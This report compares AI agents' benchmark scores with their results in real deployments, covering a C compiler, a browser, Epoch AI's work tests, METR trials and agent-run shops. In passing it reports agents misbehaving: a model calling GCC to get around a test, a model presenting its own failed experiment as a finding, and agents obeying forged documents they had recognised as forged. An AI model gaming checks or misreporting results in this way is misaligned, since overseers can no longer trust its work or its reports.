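Carlini had given the same project to earlier models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 wrote one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program. Opus 4.6's compiler could compile Linux. This is useful evidence of progress because the goal stayed the same, although Carlini's methods may have improved too.

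### Cursor's browser

Wilson Lin, an engineer at Cursor, used many more agents to build a web browser called FastRender. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes hundreds of agents working at once on one project, and reports more than a million lines of code and trillions of tokens. *FastRender*, a summary of the project, reports a peak of 2,000 agents and a total of more than 30,000 commits (saved changes to the code) in about a week. It also mentions thousands of commits an hour. At 2,000 an hour, the agents would have reached 30,000 in 15 hours, so they probably worked at full capacity for only a small part of the week.

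Cursor does not appear to have published the cost of its browser. Carlini's compiler cost about $9 per million tokens on average. At that rate, one trillion tokens would cost $9 million. Cursor may have paid much less per token, but its browser probably still cost far more than the compiler.

The project began as Lin's personal test of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Cursor's *Towards self-driving codebases* explains that a single agent failed because the job overwhelmed it, so the company gave agents separate roles. Planners, sometimes helped by sub-planners, divided the work into tasks, and workers carried them out. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether the project was finished (Willison, 2026). Carlini's agents had no planners or judge, so a long software build does not require a hierarchy.

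The browser did run; Willison tried it and posted screenshots before interviewing Lin in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026). Shortly before hearing of the project, Willison had predicted that somebody would build a full web browser mostly with AI by 2029. FastRender came years before that, but it is better described as a rendering engine, the part of a browser that turns a page's code into what appears on the screen.

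We have less evidence of FastRender's quality than of the compiler's. Carlini listed the compiler's known defects and reported its results on tests written by other people. The best-known figures for FastRender are counts of lines and commits, and the study of GitHub developers showed that the amount of code is a poor measure of the amount of finished software. A fairer measure would be the share of ordinary websites that FastRender displays correctly, compared with an established browser.

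In February, Cursor turned the research into a product by offering long-running agents to everyone on three of its paid plans, according to its *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* (2026).

### An operating system in eight days

By November, models could do more of the coordination themselves. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment, as reported by Anthropic, in which one engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system. The model started from an empty folder and directed more than 1,000 other agents, which wrote, tested and reviewed code around the clock for eight days.

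The system boots on a laptop and has its own kernel, permanent file storage, and drivers for the disk, keyboard and network. It also has windows, a login screen and an installer. It is broader in scope than a compiler, yet the agents finished it in about half the time. Carlini had to write the software that kept 16 agents from interfering with each other, whereas Anthropic credits Fable 5.2 with coordinating more than 60 times as many.

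Anthropic chose this example to promote a new model, so it may be the best of several attempts. A list of features is also weak evidence of reliability. An operating system that starts correctly may still lose files after a month of use, and eight days of development is too short to find out.

### Why automatic tests allow long runs

A project with thousands of steps seems to require an agent that almost never makes mistakes. Without any checks, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has practically no chance of getting 2,000 steps all right (0.95^2000). An agent that is right 99.9% of the time has only a 14% chance.

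If a test catches every failure and the agent tries again until it passes, the project ends without errors after about 2,000 ÷ 0.95 = 2,105 attempts, even though the agent still succeeds on only 95% of them. At the compiler's price of $10 a session, the 105 extra attempts cost about $1,000.

If the test misses one failure in ten, about ten errors remain in the finished program, and later steps may build on them. Carlini writes that the test has to be nearly perfect, because otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem. In real projects, steps also affect each other. Late in the compiler project, a fix in one place often caused a fault in another. Carlini, who used to look for security holes in commercial software, worries that programmers will see the tests pass and release programs that nobody has examined.

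An agent running a shop has few such checks. Once Claudius could see what the shop had paid, it could avoid selling tungsten cubes below cost, but an agent can't test whether anyone will buy a candle when it orders one. Claudius and Luna also had no equivalent of GCC, which for them would have been a working shop in the same place whose decisions they could compare with their own.

Mistakes are also harder to reverse in a shop than in a software build. Carlini's agents could discard bad code and start again for a few dollars. An agent running a shop can't take back a cube it has sold at a loss, and an agent that dismisses an employee can't go back and find out whether a warning would have worked.

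The software projects also had no customers. In the newsroom, a reporter could talk the agents into giving their stock away. A compiler is checked by tests, and an agent gains nothing there by being agreeable, because persuasion can't make wrong output pass. An agent can sometimes get around a test, as when the compiler calls GCC for code that it can't make small enough.

Tests also help agents cope with poor memory. The compiler agents, like those in the AI Village, relied on written notes between sessions. If an agent wrongly noted that a feature worked, a failing test could soon expose the error. The Village agents had no automatic check to reveal that their mailing list did not exist.

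Still, good tests are not enough by themselves, because retries help only if an agent can at least occasionally find a solution. The agents had a clear target of 32 kilobytes for the start-up code and never met it. Efficiency is also easy to measure, and Carlini assigned one agent to make the compiled programs more efficient, but they remained less efficient than GCC's.

### Epoch AI's own work as a test

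Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, has tested models on work that no program can grade. The project grew out of a February 2026 attempt by Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, to hand parts of his job to AI. In an Epoch AI essay, Ho proposed choosing tasks that people regularly do at work, judging how well AI does them, and repeating the test as models improve. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the agents failed every task, though Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade.

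In October, Epoch ran the first larger round, giving six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received roughly the information a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

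Epoch then graded the results against a list of requirements it applies to its employees' work. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over to the agent. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, at 65%.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported a second round in November that included newer models. Staff again graded the work by hand. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor on one task, the analysis of a data centre.

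This test grades models on real, open-ended work of a kind that tests of software building leave out. No model worked in a job for weeks, so the test cannot show whether an agent would lose track of its goals after a month or damage Epoch's reputation by publishing an error.

Epoch also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, so its study allows a direct comparison between benchmark results and graded work. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, and Zvi's *AI #195* notes that GPT-6.2 Astra matched it.

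| | Round | Epoch Capabilities Index | Average on Epoch's own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October | 166 | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 169 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 174 | 82% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | About 174 | 65% |

The two November models were level on the index but 17 points apart on Epoch's work. OpenAI's newer model had gained about 5 points on the index since October, but its average on the work was no higher. Anthropic's had gained 8 points on the index and 17 on the work. Changes between the rounds or chance could explain some of this. If the gap between two models typically varies by 25 points from task to task, an average over 11 tasks has a margin of error of about plus or minus 15 points. Under that assumption, a real difference is likely, but it could be much smaller or larger than 17 points.

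### Where the models fell short

The models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst where they had to decide what mattered. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models' abilities, a mistake that correct code would not have prevented.

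Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart with too much information. Epoch's designer made a simple chart from the same assignment. In November, Hong found that models doing research tasks reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people.

That preference makes it harder to repeat Carlini's success in office work. Epoch allowed one attempt, whereas the compiler agents had nearly 2,000 sessions and a new employee usually gets comments on a draft. More attempts might well raise the scores, but an agent working alone has to recognize its best draft, and one that prefers its own cluttered chart to a designer's clear one will keep the wrong version. Using a second agent as a judge, as Cursor did, would help only if the judge had better taste. Epoch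 could test this by having each model revise its work several times, once with comments from staff and once with only its own.

The length of the work is probably not the main obstacle. Mantell and Stewart report results from *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game that requires long stretches of play without help. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its games at the basic difficulty, though six months earlier the best models had struggled to win at all. On the hardest setting it won 17%, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players. The game has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a model can do well at it without the judgment that Epoch's research required.

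The scores are also weak evidence of how much of Epoch's work AI could take over. The easiest requirements may account for most of the points. If a report meets 82% of the requirements, an expert still has to find and fix the failures, and may have to read the whole report to do so. According to Hong and colleagues, Epoch would have rejected or revised every October result if a person had submitted it.

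Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. A person can see within seconds whether a simple chart is right, so an agent that sometimes fails can still save time.

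## Why results in the field differ from benchmark scores

AI has done both worse and better in the field than benchmark scores suggested. Experienced developers worked more slowly with AI, although experts had predicted it would save them a lot of time, while Claude agents wrote a compiler far bigger than their measured time horizon suggested they could. Researchers and the people who ran the trials have proposed seven main explanations. Most fit only some of the cases, and some have much more evidence behind them than others.

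### Code that passes tests but is not ready to use

An automatic test checks only what somebody thought to test. Maintainers who decide whether to merge a change (accept it into the project) also consider its documentation, its style and whether the next programmer will understand it. An agent can therefore pass every test with work that maintainers would send back. Training may widen this gap. In a January note, one of the time-horizon paper's main authors points out that AI companies can train models on any task that a program can grade, so benchmarks made of such tasks tend to overstate the models' abilities (METR, 2026).

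METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared the two standards on 18 tasks from its developer trial, 15 from the stdlib project and three from the Hypothesis project. The tasks had taken the maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, averaging 1.3 hours. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them alone. Its code passed the maintainers' own tests, which the agent had not seen, 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points.

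METR's staff also read 15 of the attempts, each for a different task, and found none that a maintainer could merge as it stood.

| Problem | Share of the 11 attempts that failed the tests | Share of the 4 attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar faults | 73% | 75% |
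| Other weaknesses in the code | 64% | 50% |

Four passing attempts are too few to estimate how often passing work is fit to merge. Even if half of all passing attempts were, a sample of four would contain none about 6% of the time. The review is better evidence that small faults accumulate, because every attempt had at least three of the five problems. METR estimated that the average attempt needed 42 minutes of repair. The average attempt that passed the tests needed an estimated 26 minutes, which is about a third of the time the maintainers had needed for the whole task. Both projects have high standards, and METR did little to tune the agent's setup, so the gap could be smaller on other projects or with a better-tuned agent.

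In a larger study, METR (2026) used working maintainers instead of its own staff as reviewers. Four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written changes. Five models released between mid-2024 and autumn 2025 had written them to address 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports and requests in open-source projects. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and did not tell the maintainers who had written each change. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR scored the models relative to that rate, and an acceptance rate of 34% became a score of 50%.

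After this adjustment, the merge rate was still 24 points below the test score on average, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of these had only stylistic faults, but others did not solve the problem or broke something else. The gap varied a good deal between projects and was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest.

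METR also converted both measures into time horizons.

| | 50% horizon by automatic tests | 50% horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

These figures are rough because SWE-bench tasks vary little in length and METR had to extrapolate. Models' measured performance and their ranking both depend on whether tests or maintainers judge the work. GPT-5 came second by the tests but tied for last by the maintainers' decisions.

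The agents were at a disadvantage because each had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the work after comments. But METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents. METR does not conclude that the models are incapable of mergeable work, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that tests taken from open-source changes often check for one particular solution and may reject others that work. METR found little of this in its sample, where maintainers reviewed failed attempts on 27 issues and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) advised against using the benchmark at all because its problems or solutions have entered training data. This contamination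 raises a model's score without making the model more useful.

The gap between tests and usable work helps explain why METR's developers spent so much time cleaning up AI code, and why Epoch's staff rejected work from models with record benchmark scores. It can't explain why Claudius did worse with real customers in Project Vend than Claude had done on average in the Vending-Bench simulation, because both measured money.

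### Errors that accumulate

If an agent gets each step of a long job right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the job, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes 100 steps 37% of the time and 500 steps less than 1% of the time.

The picture changes if somebody notices the mistakes. When the agent, a test or a colleague catches and repairs a fraction c of all errors, the chance of success becomes:

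P = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − c))ⁿ

If nine errors in ten are repaired, c is 0.9 and only one step in 1,000 leaves lasting damage. The agent then completes 100 steps about 90% of the time and 500 steps about 61% of the time. The difference would be hard to see on a benchmark of ten-step tasks, where the agent would score 90% without repairs and 99% with them.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate how many steps an agent has a 50% chance of completing. If p is the agent's accuracy on each step, the number is ln(0.5)/ln(p), which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement in accuracy that looks negligible on short tasks can therefore multiply the length of job an agent can finish.

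Both formulas assume that errors are independent, so that one mistake does not make the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning. They gave the model a list of words, each paired with a number. On each turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. In some conversations they replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, a chosen share of which were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models had the same weakness, but "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, mostly did not.

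Gemini 2.5 Pro's behaviour in the AI Village looks similar. Its notes filled up with supposed software bugs, and it kept finding more. Yet it is a thinking model. An agent that reads its own notes every session may be misled by them in ways that a running-total task can't reproduce.

Other studies of accuracy over long runs are weaker. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last third, but the tasks were artificial and most of the nine models were small or old. The paper's projections for real benchmarks also don't follow from its formula. Accuracy of 61% per step gives a 2% chance of completing eight steps, but the paper reports 42%. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues that success falls faster than independent errors would predict. One of its ten models succeeded on 22% of long tasks, compared with a predicted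 33%. Across all ten, however, average success fell more slowly than that calculation predicts. It fell from 76% on short tasks to about 50% on tasks roughly four times as long, compared with a predicted 34%.

How often agents catch their mistakes matters as much as how often they make them. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues had Claude read the complete records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error typically came about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on the evidence. The sample leaves out every run that an agent rescued, so the 88% figure is not the share of all errors that agents miss.

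Claudius and Cash failed in this way in the newsroom, where they recognized that the minutes were forged but obeyed them anyway. In the AI Village, the agents' notes recorded both a charity's rejection and an endorsement it never gave. But accumulated error explains little of the first Anthropic shop's losses. Selling a cube below cost loses as much money on the first day as on the thirtieth, and Claudius went back to work after the episode when it believed it was a person.

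### Whether the risk of failure changes during a task

If researchers knew how the risk of failure changes during a task, they could use results on short tasks to predict how well an agent would do a month of work. If the risk is constant, as *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* proposes, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-day jobs would complete a quarter of two-day jobs.

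People's success rates seemed to fall more slowly with task length than a constant risk of failure would predict. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours. A constant risk would mean success on 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. One possible reason is that people are better than AI agents at repairing earlier mistakes.

Hamilton (2026) then fitted a curve that lets the risk change:

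S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

An agent's chance of success depends on how long the task is relative to its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. It also depends on k, which describes how the risk of failure changes during the task. The risk is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is less than 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, which persuaded Toby Ord to give up the constant rate in his half-life paper. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, also by Ord, puts k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. On a task four times as long as the horizon, the chance of success is 6% at constant risk and 20% at k = 0.6. On a task a quarter as long as the horizon, it is 84% at constant risk and 74% at k = 0.6.

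Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves of success rate against task length cannot show that an agent's risk of failure falls during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task without failing, and a 10% chance for each hour of a hard one. If half of the tasks are easy and half are hard, it completes 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks. Its failure rate appears to drop from 50% in the first hour to 18% in the second, although the hourly risk is constant for each kind of task.

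Repeated attempts at the same task can help distinguish between the two possibilities. Zhao used METR's records to compare how often one attempt succeeds with how often two attempts at the same task both succeed. No model showed clear signs of a falling risk, and for five of the strongest models in METR's older data, the risk appeared to rise. In the newer data, this depended on whether METR had timed people on the tasks or estimated the times. Zhao's method also assumes that a longer task behaves like a shorter one that continues, which nobody can check without observing the same task at several lengths. For now, the time-horizon curve is not a sound basis for predicting how an agent will do in its fourth week in a shop.

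### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Benchmark tasks come with everything needed to solve them, whereas real work often depends on past conversations, old decisions and customers' habits. METR compares the human completion times on its tasks to those of a new employee or a freelancer, so an agent that matches a newcomer on the benchmark may still be far behind the person who normally does the job.

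METR's developer trial supports this. Becker and colleagues found the greatest slowdown on the tasks that developers knew best, though the evidence comes only from comparisons within a small sample.

METR's test of an agent on 18 tasks suggests that missing knowledge explains only part of the gap. METR checked that the written task descriptions were sufficient, and both projects hold their discussions in public. The agent passed the tests on 38% of tasks averaging 1.3 hours, which is close to what its one-hour horizon on METR's benchmark would predict. So the main programming in these real projects was no harder for it than the benchmark. It fell short mostly on documentation, tests and formatting, for which the projects had public examples to follow. Kwa and colleagues noticed a related weakness in failed runs by earlier models, which struggled when they had to look for relevant information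 or got no clear feedback.

Agents also fail when they have the information they need. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart. Claudius had an offer of $100 for drinks that sold for $15 but did not pursue the sale. The tungsten cubes are a better example of missing information, because the first shop had no record of its costs.

### People who bargain, deceive or lose interest

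Vending-Bench simulated customers with a formula, so they could not ask for a discount. Real customers learn which requests work and tell their colleagues. Anthropic describes Claudius's results after the upgrades as uneven. The agent had become much better at finding goods, setting prices and completing sales with honest customers, but staff could still trick it.

The closest thing to an experiment is a comparison of the same phase-two system in two places. It usually made a profit in Anthropic's offices and gave everything away in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom, although Anthropic's staff were also more willing to correct it.

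People's loss of interest has improved some results and worsened others. The shop's margins rose partly because Anthropic's employees grew tired of haggling, and the AI Village's second fundraiser did worse because fewer people were watching. Neither change reflects the agents' ability. Benchmarks avoid this problem because a simulated customer's behavior doesn't change with repeated runs.

Simulations can include some of this behaviour. The newer version of Vending-Bench has dishonest suppliers, and its designers could add customers who forge documents. But designers can only add tricks they think of, and few would have anticipated someone telling a vending machine agent that it was in Moscow in 1962.

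Trickery has no bearing on METR's trials, in which the developers wanted the AI to succeed, or on the compiler, which had no customers.

### Permits, deliveries and demand

Some obstacles would have stopped a person too. San Francisco asked for three to four weeks' notice for a park clean-up, and the AI Village had given its agents one week. Andon Market would have needed more than eight times its actual sales to break even, so a better manager alone would probably not have saved it. In Andon Labs' simulation, by contrast, the designers knew of a profitable strategy, which they had calculated would make about $63,000 a year.

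Benchmarks include some of these obstacles. Vending-Bench has delivery delays, and several of its simulated businesses failed because the agents misread them. Late deliveries are therefore a poor explanation for worse results in the field, unless the real delays are longer or less predictable than the simulated ones.

The software around an agent can also end its work. Wang and colleagues searched the records of 58 failed runs by one team of agents. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding program then submitted a final answer that no agent had written. Most of these runs had been labeled as a different agent's fault.

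One way to separate such limits from poor work is to compare the agent with a competent person in the same position. That person would also have had to wait for the permit, but would not have charged $48 for a $25 book. Human help, by contrast, raises an agent's results above what it could achieve alone. Claudius, for example, could not have sold any cans if people had not filled the refrigerator.

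### An agent's score and a person's working time

A benchmark score measures an agent working alone, but a productivity trial also counts the time a person spends writing instructions, waiting and checking. Benchmark scores can therefore rise while productivity falls.

A simple model shows how. Let T be the time a person needs to do the task by hand, p the chance that the agent's work is usable, and a the time spent on instructing, waiting and checking. If the person redoes every failed task from scratch, the expected time with AI is:

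a + (1 − p)T

AI saves time only when a, the time spent instructing the agent and checking its work, is less than pT, where p is the agent's chance of success and T is the time the person would need to do the task alone. An agent with a one-hour horizon has a p of 0.5 on a task that takes a newcomer 60 minutes, so the newcomer gains if instructing and checking take less than 30 minutes. METR's staff were at least five times as fast as outside contractors on METR's own code. At five times the speed, an insider would finish the same task in 12 minutes and gain only if instructing and checking took less than six. The same agent, with the same benchmark score, would help the newcomer but could easily slow down the insider.

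In practice, people repair bad work more often than they discard it. On METR's 18 tasks, repairs would have taken an average of 42 minutes, compared with 78 minutes for doing the task by hand. That leaves 36 minutes for everything else, enough for a modest saving, but the developers in the trial were still slower with AI. METR's repair estimates may be too low, since its reviewers could refer to the finished human version and a developer cannot. The trial's participants also worked with the AI and did not usually hand it a whole task.

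METR's January note warns against converting a time horizon directly into a speedup. Researchers would first have to measure how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code by hand on tasks of each length. A model with twice the horizon may need half as many corrections, but each could take longer because the failures are more complicated. Some work is worth handing to an agent only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time.

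A score on one kind of task also may not carry over to another. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and clicking than for software tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had a software horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, so that ratio would give it a horizon of three to seven minutes for screen work. A horizon that short makes the AI Village's weeks of misclicks much less surprising.

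People working with AI can also get better results than an agent tested alone, because they choose suitable tasks and reject bad output. Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes merged into the public code of OpenAI's Codex between April 2025 and June 2026, using three AI models to estimate how long the work would have taken an experienced developer without AI. On a small but growing share of working days, the estimate for one contributor's merged changes exceeded 24 hours. METR's comparable estimates were typically off by a factor of two to three. If Epoch AI's estimates were too high by that much, 24 hours would really be 8 to 12, not far from an ordinary day's work, so the growth in the share of such days is more informative than the 24-hour threshold.

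### How much model age explains

Trials take months to run and write up, and AI companies release better models in the meantime. METR's study of maintainers came out in March 2026, but the newest model it tested was from the previous September. Time horizons have recently doubled every 131 days, so they would have roughly doubled between those dates. Readers who apply an old trial's results to current models will therefore underestimate those models.

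Model age does not explain why the same model does better on a benchmark than in the field. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour when it produced no mergeable work on METR's 18 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50-minute horizon when judged by tests and an 8-minute horizon when judged by maintainers' decisions. Epoch's trial in November 2026 used the strongest models available, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

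Age matters more for predicting how long a weakness will last. A sixfold gap in time horizons is about 2.6 doublings. If mergeable work improves at the same rate as test scores, it trails them by about 11 months at the recent pace, or 18 months at the older pace of one doubling every seven months. METR's data are too uncertain to show whether the rates are the same. Merge rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only models that had set records, the difference shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 12.

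The compiler is the clearest case of a newer model making the difference. Carlini gave several versions of Claude the same project, and only the latest built a compiler that could compile Linux. Anthropic's profitable shop also had newer models, but it had new tools, procedures and managers too. METR's follow-up trial pointed towards a speedup with later tools, but because data are missing, it is unclear how much the tools contributed. In the AI Village, newer models raised a quarter as much money as their predecessors, even though they were much better.

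### Whether field trials contradict benchmarks

An agent can pass half of METR's one-hour tasks and still slow down a developer who knows the project, so the developer trial does not refute the time-horizon result. It does refute experts' predictions of large time savings. METR's study of maintainers comes closest to contradicting benchmark results, because test results and maintainers' judgments of the same code often differed. But the tests did measure what they were written to measure, and the mistake was to assume that a project would accept any code that passed them.

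Field results therefore contradicted many of the forecasts people drew from benchmark scores, but not the scores themselves. Some field results agreed with the benchmarks, and some were better.

| Case | Field result compared with what benchmarks suggested | Explanations that fit | Explanations that fit poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first shop | Worse than the average simulated run, better than the collapses | Haggling customers, missing cost records | Scoring, since both measured money |
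| Anthropic's later shops | Roughly agreed, with a profit in most weeks | Newer models, better procedures, customers who tired of haggling | Accumulated error |
| The newsroom's second week onwards | Worse | Deception, an error noticed but not corrected | Permits and deliveries |
| Andon Market | Worse | Weak demand and high rent, along with poor choice of stock | Model age, since Andon Labs kept upgrading |
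| AI Village's second fundraiser | Worse, although the models had improved | Smaller audience, limits on outreach | Model age |
| METR's 18 tasks, scored by tests | Agreed | Clear tasks and automatic scoring, as in the benchmark | Unwritten context |
| The same tasks, judged for merging | Worse | Scoring | Model age |
| METR's first developer trial | Worse than experts forecast | Different quantities, unwritten context, project standards | Deception |
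| The C compiler | Better | Thorough tests and many attempts, which stopped errors from accumulating | Unwritten context |
| Epoch's own work, November 2026 | Worse | Work that no program can score | Model age |

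## What each kind of trial can and cannot establish

Carlini's compiler proves that agents can write a program that builds Linux. It does not show how often they would succeed or which part of Carlini's setup was responsible for the success, and other kinds of trial are needed to establish either.

| Design | Example | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| One deployment | Andon Café | That a success or failure is possible | How often it happens and what causes it |
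| Repeated deployment with changes | Anthropic's office shop | Whether results improved | Which change was responsible |
| Trial randomized by task | METR's developer trials | The effect of AI on the tasks people submit | Tasks they hold back, and effects that carry over from one task to the next |
| Trial randomized by person | The Copilot trials at Microsoft and two other companies | The effect on a person's work as a whole | People who refuse to take part, and small effects unless the sample is large |

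### One run, and several

In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue for giving an agent a long task in a real setting and judging it mainly by reading its logs. In their first trial, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had to get a simple iPhone app into Apple's App Store. The agent built a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy and submitted everything in about 45 minutes. Apple approved the app ten days later. Development and submission cost $25, and checking whether Apple had replied cost about $975.

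One success was enough for the team's main purpose, which was early warning. They told Apple about the result four weeks before publishing it, because spammers might soon submit apps in bulk. But one success says little about reliability. After n successes in n independent runs, the lowest success rate compatible with the data, at 95% confidence, is:

p = 0.05^(1/n)

That is 5% after one run, 37% after three, 55% after five and 74% after ten.

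The formula also assumes that the organizers report every attempt. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, and a company could publish only the successes. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem with AI-written papers submitted to conferences, since a developer can announce the acceptances without mentioning the rejections.

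Kirgis and colleagues tested research ability in another way. They gave agents the central question of an unpublished paper, six days and $3,000 worth of model use, and asked researchers who had written that paper to review the result. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted two such questions, and the reviewers rejected both of its papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

A failure like this could come from a bad scaffold, the software around the model, so the team repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. The second agent also ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new, so a fault in the first scaffold is an unlikely explanation. The study had five runs, including two pilots, which is too few to estimate how often such agents fail.

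Repeating a deployment can show what caused a difference in results if the organizers change one thing at a time. Carlini came fairly close by giving successive models the same project. Anthropic's shop changed in four ways (model, tools, instructions and extra agents), and Anthropic observed only a few of the 16 possible combinations. Outside conditions can also change between runs, as the audience did between the AI Village's two fundraisers.

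### Randomizing tasks or people

Random assignment helps show whether AI caused a difference in results. Randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI can work even with a small group of people, but it fails if they hold back tasks from the trial, as they did in METR's follow-up. It also depends on one task not affecting the next. A developer who fixes a bug with AI on Monday may learn where the relevant code is and work faster without AI on Tuesday, so the comparison would understate the benefit of AI.

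Randomizing people avoids that problem and can capture slower effects, such as a change in what people choose to work on. Its weak point is that the group assigned to work without AI may still get help from it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, warns that these participants can use commercial AI after hours, come across AI answers in a search engine, or pick up information from participants who have AI. Suppose AI cuts a 100-minute job to 70 minutes, and a third of the comparison group secretly uses it. The group then averages 90 minutes, and the trial measures a saving of 22% instead of the true 30%.

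In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such trials and describe emerging remedies for these problems, including shared libraries of standard tasks. *Cyborg evals* proposes dropping the group without AI and instead comparing people using current models with people using the next generation. METR's pilot with Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 used this design.

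Random assignment does not guarantee strong evidence. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that new claims about AI's effects have a p-value below 0.005. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if AI made no difference. The slowdown in METR's first trial has a p-value of about 0.03, judging by its confidence interval, so it meets the usual threshold of 0.05 but not the stricter one.

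The guidelines also offer a template for stating results, with slots for the people, the task, the comparison and the period. A headline such as "AI slows programmers down" omits these limits from the result of METR's trial. With the template, the result would read roughly as follows: among 16 experienced developers working on their own open-source projects in early 2025, tasks took an estimated 19% longer (between 2% and 39%) when AI was allowed than when it was banned.

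### Project Deal: random assignment inside a deployment

Researchers can also randomize which model people get. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) did this in a week-long market for second-hand goods among 69 employees in its San Francisco office. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Each person's answers became the instructions for their agent, which had $100 to spend. The agents then haggled over Slack, and nobody could step in or approve a deal.

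Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time. In Runs A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In Runs B and C, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only Run A was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods. Participants learned which run was real, and how the runs differed, only after completing a survey about the results.

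| Outcome | Estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received as a seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid as a buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

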